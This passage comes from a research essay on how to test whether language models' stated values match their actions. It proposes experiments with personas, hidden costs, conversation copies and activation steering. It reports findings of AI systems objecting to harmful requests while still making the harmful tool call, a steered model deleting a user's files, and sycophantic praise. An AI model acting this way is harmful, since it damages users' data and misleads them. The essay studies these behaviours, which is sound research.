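The separate-routes explanation also fits the *Lumen-bench* cases, in which a model objects to a harmful request but makes the harmful tool call anyway. Training could teach a model to refuse in words without teaching it to withhold the call. But a model's words usually influence its acts when both are in the same conversation, as they did for sycophancy, so the explanation is incomplete without a reason why the objection didn't influence the call.

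### Where the routes join

Training can make a model's words and acts agree, which limits how much the separate-routes explanation can account for. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen3-32B to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters. For Gregor Samsa, for instance, it chose between washing machines that differed in noise, price and three other respects. Random weights determined what each character cared about, so the model couldn't guess the preferences from common sense. The researchers never told the model the weights or trained it to report them.

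After 1,000 training steps, the model's choices matched the intended weights well (a correlation of 0.82), but the weights it reported correlated only weakly with its choices (0.25). After 3,000 steps, the choices were only somewhat better (0.92), and the reports had become accurate (0.83). Practice at choosing also taught the model to describe its choices, but that ability came much later.

The researchers then looked for a shared mechanism. They trained small add-ons for new characters, some on the early version of the model and some on the later one, and estimated how much each part contributed to choosing and to reporting. The patterns for the two tasks had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, where 1 means identical. To check this, the researchers switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other.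 The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the add-on's effect.

In the accurate models, the information about preferences was also stored in earlier layers. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model's existing machinery for putting information into words can only use what is available early enough. This would explain how a model can act on a preference it can't report, and the gap between words and acts would then depend on where training stores the information.

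*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which models trained to make risky choices then called themselves risk-seeking, even when training could change only a single steering vector. So one direction can affect both what a model says about risk and how it acts, although none of the nine methods in the steering study reliably found such a direction in models without that training. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, also captured most of a learned, self-aware behavior with one steering vector. But they found separate representations for different tasks, so an accurate self-description in one domain is no reason to expect one in another. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) notes that models without special training describe their learned behavior unreliably.

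An accurate report doesn't prove that one disposition produces both a model's words and its acts, either. In an earlier experiment with random preference weights, the reported weights correlated with the actual ones at 0.54 in one model and 0.50 in another. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that training may have stored a separate fact about the preferences, which the model retrieves when asked. Its words and acts would then agree because both came from the same training, and further training could change one without the other. The shared parts that Atkinson and colleagues found are evidence against this in their own accurate models, but the similarity scores of accurate and inaccurate models overlapped, so some accurate models may have worked this way.

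Model size may matter too. In the same series of experiments, Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters learned to choose well but not to report accurately, except when the researchers trained only the early layers of the 14-billion-parameter model. The models in the steering study had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the separation there may be partly due to their small size. But Blandfort and Pawar found no detectable improvement in self-knowledge in far larger models.

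Separate routes could also explain any gap between words and acts, and any agreement too, if training happened to teach both routes the same thing. So the explanation is informative only with independent evidence that something affects a model's words without affecting its acts, or the reverse. That evidence exists for risk-taking in small models and, tentatively, for harmfulness in models given deliberately bad training. Nobody has produced it for honesty toward a hopeful writer.

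Trade-offs and personas could still affect how a model acts even if no single disposition lay behind both its words and its acts. A scale for comparing options, such as the preference vector that Gilg and colleagues found, could guide a chatbot's choice between being candid with a writer and praising their work, without affecting its answers about values. The chatbot would then have an attitude toward honesty, and honesty could still conflict with pleasing the writer. But asking the chatbot about honesty would measure something else, so researchers would have to estimate that attitude from other acts, such as how it reviews a dull story when the review has no consequences for the writer.

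## Which experiments could tell the explanations apart?

To test whether trade-offs explain a say-do gap, researchers usually describe in the prompt something the model would lose by acting on its value, increase that loss, and see whether the model acts on the value less often. But the description may also change which persona replies, and shifting personas can produce the same decline as a single attitude weighed against real losses, so this result can't distinguish between the explanations.

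An experiment can separate the explanations only if they predict different results. Under the first of four accounts, the model has one attitude and acts on it less when doing so means giving up more. Under the second, the context selects among personas that ignore what they would give up. The third combines these, so each persona has its own attitude and weighs what it would give up by acting on it. Under the fourth, separate routes produce the model's words and its acts. The table shows what each account predicts in four experiments.

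| Account | Several costs in several contexts | A price charged but never mentioned | Two acts in separate copies of a conversation | A rising price with the persona held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attitude with costs | Same cost order, same gaps between acts | Model acts on the value less | Unrelated | Full drop |
| Personas that don't weigh costs | Order depends on the personas each context calls up | No response to the charge itself | Go together | No drop |
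| Personas that each weigh costs | Same order, but narrower gaps where personas mix | Model acts on the value less | Go together | Smaller drop |
| Separate routes | Acts can shift while statements stay put | Acts can respond while statements don't | Acts may go together, but not with statements | Statements needn't follow acts |

The separate-routes account only covers how a model's statements relate to its actions, so it could be true alongside any of the other three explanations of the actions themselves. Each experiment therefore also needs to elicit a statement of the same value, in a context that doesn't include the model's decisions.

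### Committing to costs and personas beforehand

Both main explanations can be made to fit almost any result after the fact, so before collecting data, researchers should write down which acts they expect to be harder and why. They should also record which personas each context is likely to bring out, and how those personas behave when the trade-off isn't involved.

Researchers can sometimes calculate in advance how confident a model should be before it acts. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had models read transcripts of Werewolf, a party game in which one player has a secret role, and decide whether to vote a player out. One prompt told the model to act if the chance that this player was the werewolf exceeded one third. Another said that missing the werewolf was twice as bad as accusing an innocent player, and another offered a bet that won two points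 or lost one. Anyone trying to do well on average should act when the probability exceeds one third in all three cases.

Weaker models used different thresholds for the three wordings, and often bet only at a higher probability. The strongest models used nearly the same threshold for each wording, which suggests that capable models can respond to a payoff and not just to how the prompt describes it. But the payoffs existed only in the prompt, and the decisions depended on judgments of fact, not on values.

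There is no such formula for how much candor would hurt a hopeful writer. Researchers could instead ask people, or the model itself in separate conversations, which of two writers a bad review would upset more, and use those judgments as the measure of harm. Jaipersaud and Creager measured the severity of harms in much this way, then used those measurements to predict choices.

### Crossing costs with contexts

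Suppose researchers ask a chatbot for a verdict on the same dull story in three situations. An editor asks about a stranger's story, a writer asks about something written over a weekend, and a writer asks about two years of work. The researchers predict that candor will get harder in that order, with costs of −2, 0 and 2. They repeat all three requests at the end of a coding session and at the end of a long talk about the user's divorce. If the chatbot's attitude toward honesty is 1 after the coding and −1 after the talk, the Rasch formula gives these chances of a candid verdict:

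| Who asks | Cost | After coding (attitude 1) | After the talk (attitude −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An editor, about a stranger's story | −2 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| A writer, about a weekend's work | 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| A writer, about two years' work | 2 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

Candor is much rarer after the talk, but the order stays the same, and neighboring rows differ by two points in log-odds in both columns. If the chatbot were more candid with the two-year writer than with the editor in only one context, that would count against a shared cost scale. A cost-based account could still hold if each persona had its own costs, but researchers would then have to predict those costs separately.

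The test can't show whether the −1 belongs to a different persona, because an extra two-point penalty on every act would give the same numbers.

The gaps are more informative than the order if personas mix within a context. Suppose two personas with attitudes of 3 and −1 each reply half the time, and both face the costs in the table. The overall rates are then 86%, 61% and 39%. The order stays the same, but the gaps in log-odds shrink from 2 to about 1.4 and 0.9. A model that answers more erratically in one context will also have narrower gaps there, so researchers should check its consistency on questions that don't involve the value.

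Personas that don't make trade-offs can also produce the predicted order, if two years of work evoke an encouraging-friend persona more often than a weekend's work does. In some contexts, researchers can prevent most of this shifting by assigning the model a persona. If that persona doesn't make trade-offs, the model should be about equally candid in all three situations, so a steep fall in candor would be evidence against the persona explanation. But researchers have to check that the model adopted the persona. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) reports that models told to answer as people of high and low ability differed in accuracy by only 0.56 percentage points.

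Three acts are too few because they have only six possible orders, so the orders from two unrelated contexts would match by chance one time in six. Six acts have 720 possible orders, which would reduce chance matches to one in 720.

The researchers would test for separate routes by adding a statement that is about as easy to endorse as candor with the editor is to show. If words and acts share an attitude, endorsement should also fall from 95% to 73% after the talk. If endorsement stays at 95% while all three acts become rarer, words and acts don't share an attitude.

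Smolin and Wilder have come closest to this design, although they studied beliefs. For each case, they collected three of the model's reports of how probable something was and 13 decisions that depended on that probability. They then fitted a formula that used one number, the model's degree of belief, to explain all 16 answers. In the most capable models, they could use a belief inferred from the reports to predict the order of pairs of decisions correctly roughly 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Allowing a second number didn't improve the predictions. For matters of fact, then, these models' statements and hypothetical decisions seem to share a source, so a similar test for values is worth running.

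### Does a scale mean the same thing for every model?

Comparing contexts this way assumes measurement invariance, meaning that a scale works the same way for everyone it measures. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) offers a way to check this, using translated tests of ability. The researchers rank the questions by difficulty in each language and calculate how well all the rankings agree, from about 0 if they agree no more than chance to 1 if they are identical. They also look for individual questions that work differently in another language than in English. In a test of values, contexts would replace languages and acts would replace questions.

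*Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) adds a term to the Rasch formula instead. The method places models and questions on a map, and the further a model is from a question, the lower its predicted chance of answering correctly. An act that is unusually hard for one persona would appear far from that persona on the map.

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine models rate social media comments on a ten-item hatefulness scale that other researchers had built from human ratings with the Rasch approach. When the models' ratings set the scale instead, two of the ten items changed rank, and the severe items, such as dehumanizing people and calling for genocide, were much further apart. The human and model scales still ranked the comments similarly (a correlation of 0.916), so a scale can seem to work well even if its items have shifted.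 Sachdeva and Boudol follow the Rasch tradition in treating a poor fit as information about the items or raters, rather than adding terms until the formula fits.

Personas may also vary too little to test the formula properly. In *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, Song and Hong (2026) had GPT-OSS 120B answer 14 questions about digital skills as 1,300 different Korean adults. On the scale they had fitted to human answers, the personas' answers to 12 of the 14 questions were more predictable than they should be under the Rasch model. Among people over 60 with little schooling, 86% gave the lowest answer to every question about using a computer, but none of the matching personas did. Scanning for malware was the hardest task for both people and personas, but the gap in difficulty between it and the other tasks was much larger for the personas, which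 an experiment that checked only the order of difficulty would miss.

Song and Hong also tried to restore the missing low answers by changing the instructions, the order of the answer options and the information about each persona, but none of these changes worked. They had registered the attempts and the outcomes they would measure before generating the answers.

An even simpler problem is that models may favor one end of a scale, or one labeled option, whatever the question. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a personality questionnaire that included opposites, such as worrying about things and keeping one's cool. People who agree with one tend to reject the other, but models that agreed more with one kind of statement tended to agree more with its opposite too. Meyer and colleagues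 attribute 81–90% of the variation between models to this bias, compared with 9–16% between people. The bias was weaker in more capable models but didn't disappear.

A model's habit of saying yes would look like a strong attitude in every context, and it could leave the behaviors' order of difficulty unchanged. Candor should therefore require a "yes" in half the trials and a "no" in the other half. The same bias may explain results that look like evidence for a general disposition. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) found that one dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variation among 50 models on 45 questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which scores on the same item differed by 5–20% between translations.

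A persona's effects also depend on how the prompt is worded. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how changing one trait of an assigned persona, such as its tolerance for risk, shifted the log-odds of a model's answers. They then used the pattern of effects from one prompt to predict the effects under another. When the wording changed, a pattern fitted to the new wording predicted better in all six models tested. When only the examples or the country changed, the original pattern often predicted almost as well as before. A researcher who measures a persona with a questionnaire therefore can't assume that its traits will have the same relative influence when the model is asked for feedback.

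### Charging a price without mentioning it

Price experiments usually combine a real contingency (a consequence of what the model does) with a text cue (a passage that mentions such a consequence). Tagliabue and Dung, for example, announced a fee in coins and then deducted it. To separate the two, researchers can mention a price and never charge it, or charge a price that the model can discover only by acting.

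Suppose an agent has to review 40 stories for a magazine and then fact-check as many as it can with a fixed number of web searches. In one version, each candid verdict uses up five searches. The instructions don't mention this, but the agent can see how many searches it has left. In another version, the instructions announce the deduction, but the system never makes it. The searches help the agent do its assigned job, unlike coins that have no use.

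An agent that weighs trade-offs should become less candid as it discovers the hidden charge. It should also react to the announced charge at first, since it has no reason to doubt the announcement, and then return to its earlier candor as it finds that it isn't losing searches. The comparison should therefore use the later reviews. Personas that don't weigh trade-offs should have a lasting response to the announcement and none to the hidden charge.

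Whatever a language model learns during a conversation reaches it as text, so a falling number of remaining searches could lead it to adopt the persona of a harried, corner-cutting reviewer without weighing any trade-off. Animal-learning researchers handle a similar problem with a yoked control, in which a second animal receives the same shocks at the same moments whatever it does. A second copy of the agent would likewise lose searches whenever the first one did, regardless of its own verdicts. If both copies become equally less candid, the falling number is working as a cue. If only the copy whose verdicts use up searches changes, the agent is responding to the loss its verdicts cause, which personas that ignore consequences can't explain.

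If nothing changes, the result is ambiguous, because the agent may not have noticed the penalty. Researchers can ask the agent, in a separate copy of the conversation, what the penalty for a candid verdict is, and draw a conclusion only if it answers correctly. Applying the penalty during training would avoid the problem of stating it in text, but training also changes the model's parameters and perhaps the attitude itself.

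Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, ran a similar experiment in which 20 models chose between gambles. They either stated the odds, such as a 70% chance of $100, or listed past payoffs for each option. Models trained to reason mathematically chose much the same way in both cases, whereas ordinary conversational models changed their choices a great deal. A conversational model could therefore react differently to a described price and a discovered one because it processes odds and lists differently, even if it takes both prices into account. This makes models trained to reason better subjects. However, Ge and colleagues supplied the payoff histories, so the models hadn't earned or lost anything by their own choices.

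*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) argues that an incentive can change a rational agent's choices only by changing its options, its payoffs or its information, and that a sentence about a bonus changes only the information. In 240 runs with two models, Su told some agents that their bonus and continued employment depended on success. These agents completed 87% of their tasks, compared with 90% without the message, a difference that chance could easily explain. Giving agents more resources raised the rate to 100%.

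That comparison doesn't show that the agents responded to a real incentive. The extra resources included a stronger model for the more valuable tasks and a second try after a failure, which would help even if an agent cared about nothing. Three of the four kinds of task were also too easy to leave much room for improvement. A test of motivation would have to make the resources depend on the agent's choices.

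In the relief-button experiments, the relief really did depend on pressing the button, but the threatened loss of photos existed only in the text. Wording alone also had a large effect. With the threat to the photos unchanged, Tagliabue and colleagues found that the steered model pressed a button described as relieving its pain 55% of the time and one described as resetting its internal state 73% of the time.

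Those experiments used specially trained models, but *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) also tested an ordinary version of the smallest model. Steering with the pain direction still raised the rate at which it chose to delete the user's files from 3.5% to 48%. The steering had no detectable effect on how often it chose a relief button that harmed nobody.

### Copying a conversation before the decision

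If several personas are available, two decisions by the same persona should resemble each other more than decisions by different personas. To test this, researchers could start 200 conversations with the same opening and scripted user messages, and let the model write its own replies. The replies will differ by chance, so the model may settle on different personas in different conversations. The researchers would then make two copies of each conversation. In one, a writer asks whether a dull story is ready for literary agents. In the other, a founder asks whether a weak business plan is ready for investors.

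Suppose the model is candid in half the copies of each kind. With a single attitude, the two decisions are independent, and both are candid in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the conversations. Now suppose that half the conversations have settled on a persona that is candid 95% of the time and half on one that is candid 5% of the time. Both decisions are then candid in

0.5 × 0.95² + 0.5 × 0.05² = 45%

of the conversations. With 200 conversations, chance would rarely push the 25% above 31%, so the two are easy to tell apart. Personas that differ less are much harder to detect. Rates of 60% and 40% would give 26%.

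The copies must not see each other's answers, because a model tends to stick to what it has already said. If it made both decisions in one conversation, repeating its first answer 80% of the time and deciding afresh otherwise, a single attitude would also give 45%.

Copying too early causes the opposite error. The model may not have settled on a persona yet, as in Shanahan and colleagues' game of 20 questions, and each copy could then settle separately. The result would be 25% even if the mixture explanation were right. That result therefore counts against the mixture only if the earlier replies had a chance to settle the persona, which researchers can check by recording each conversation's position on the Assistant Axis just before copying it. These positions should vary between conversations, so coding is a poor topic, because Lu and colleagues found little drift there.

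A figure near 45% would count against a single fixed attitude, but it wouldn't prove that the personas differed. The model's replies may have raised different considerations, such as how hard rejection is for new writers, which could then lead the same persona to different decisions. The closest experiment so far, by Smolin and Wilder, shows how large this effect can be. They had two models write several separate lines of reasoning about the same case, then sampled repeated probability estimates from each line. About half the variation in the estimates for a case was between lines of reasoning rather than within them. A change of persona isn't needed to explain this, since the questions were about matters such as kidney disease.

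Researchers can reduce this problem by avoiding the topics of honesty and feedback in the earlier conversation. They can also use another copy of the conversation to test an unrelated behavior on which they have predicted the personas will differ, such as admitting a mistake in a calculation. If candor clusters by conversation but admitting mistakes doesn't, the personas they specified are not the cause.

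Another copy can include the question of whether honesty matters more than pleasing people. If the two acts correlate with each other but neither correlates with the answer, that favors the separate-routes explanation. This evidence would be weak if nearly all the answers favored honesty, because they would vary too little to correlate with anything.

None of this shows whether the personas weigh the downsides of candor. To test that, researchers would have to vary those downsides across further copies of each conversation and check whether larger ones reduce candor among copies of the same conversation as well as between different conversations. Even then, a larger downside might evoke a new persona in that copy.

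### Holding the persona fixed while the price rises

Researchers with access to a model's activations can try to block that shift. In the earlier example, where a price both added a cost and favored the indifferent persona, fixing the personas' shares reduced the drop from 33 points to 7. To look for a similar difference in a real model, researchers would record its position on the Assistant Axis at each price, then repeat the experiment while keeping the activations in the range they had with no price.

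If the rate falls just as far, a shift along this axis didn't cause the drop. If the rate no longer falls, that counts against the trade-off explanation, and a smaller fall suggests that both processes contribute. But very different characters can be equally far from the Assistant, so a full-sized drop would rule out only the persona shifts that researchers had measured. To test for shifts toward particular personas, they would need to name those personas beforehand and find a direction for each.

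Holding activations fixed could also stop the model from processing the price. To check for this, researchers can offer the model two train tickets that differ only in price while its activations are held fixed. If it doesn't pick the cheaper one, the main experiment is uninformative.

The other half of the experiment tests whether strengthening a preference offsets a greater sacrifice at a steady rate. Researchers could increase the sacrifice until the model acts on its value only 32% of the time, and then strengthen the preference by steering. If the model has a single attitude and each steering step adds one point to it, the rate rises to 56%, 78% and 90%. If the model is instead the earlier mixture of a persona that acts 95% of the time and one that acts 5% of the time, the same steps, with the sacrifice still in the prompt, raise the rate to 38%, 49% and 66%. The mixture's rate rises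 more slowly because the principled persona is already almost certain to act, and the indifferent one needs several points before it often does. In log-odds, the rate rises by 1 at each step for the single attitude, and by about 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 for the mixture.

Nobody can predict how many points a given amount of steering adds, so the evidence is whether the steps are equal. Steering can also stop working for other reasons. When Gilg and colleagues steered only one of two harmless tasks, steering it down could determine the choice, but steering it up made the model only slightly more likely to choose it, perhaps because the model already valued most harmless tasks highly. Researchers should first measure the steps when the choice requires no sacrifice, then check whether they are the same size when the sacrifice is large. They should also ask the model for the matching statement under the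 same steering. If steering changes the model's acts but not its statements, that would support separate routes, even if preference and sacrifice offset each other perfectly among the acts.

Researchers also need to fix the range of steering strengths beforehand, since weak steering does nothing and strong steering can make a model incoherent. Gilg and colleagues chose the range they display after inspecting their results, which is reasonable in exploratory work but would leave too much freedom in a test between rival explanations. A handful of random directions is too small a control. Tagliabue and colleagues' pain direction had a clearly larger effect on the harmful relief buttons than the average of ten random directions, but when they tried 100, 22 had at least as large an effect.

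Two teams have already done parts of this experiment. Gilg and colleagues steered preferences under several personas, and Lu and colleagues limited drift away from the Assistant, but neither team varied how much the model had to give up to act on a value. The teams also used different models, so anyone combining their methods will first have to find the preference direction and the Assistant direction in the same model.
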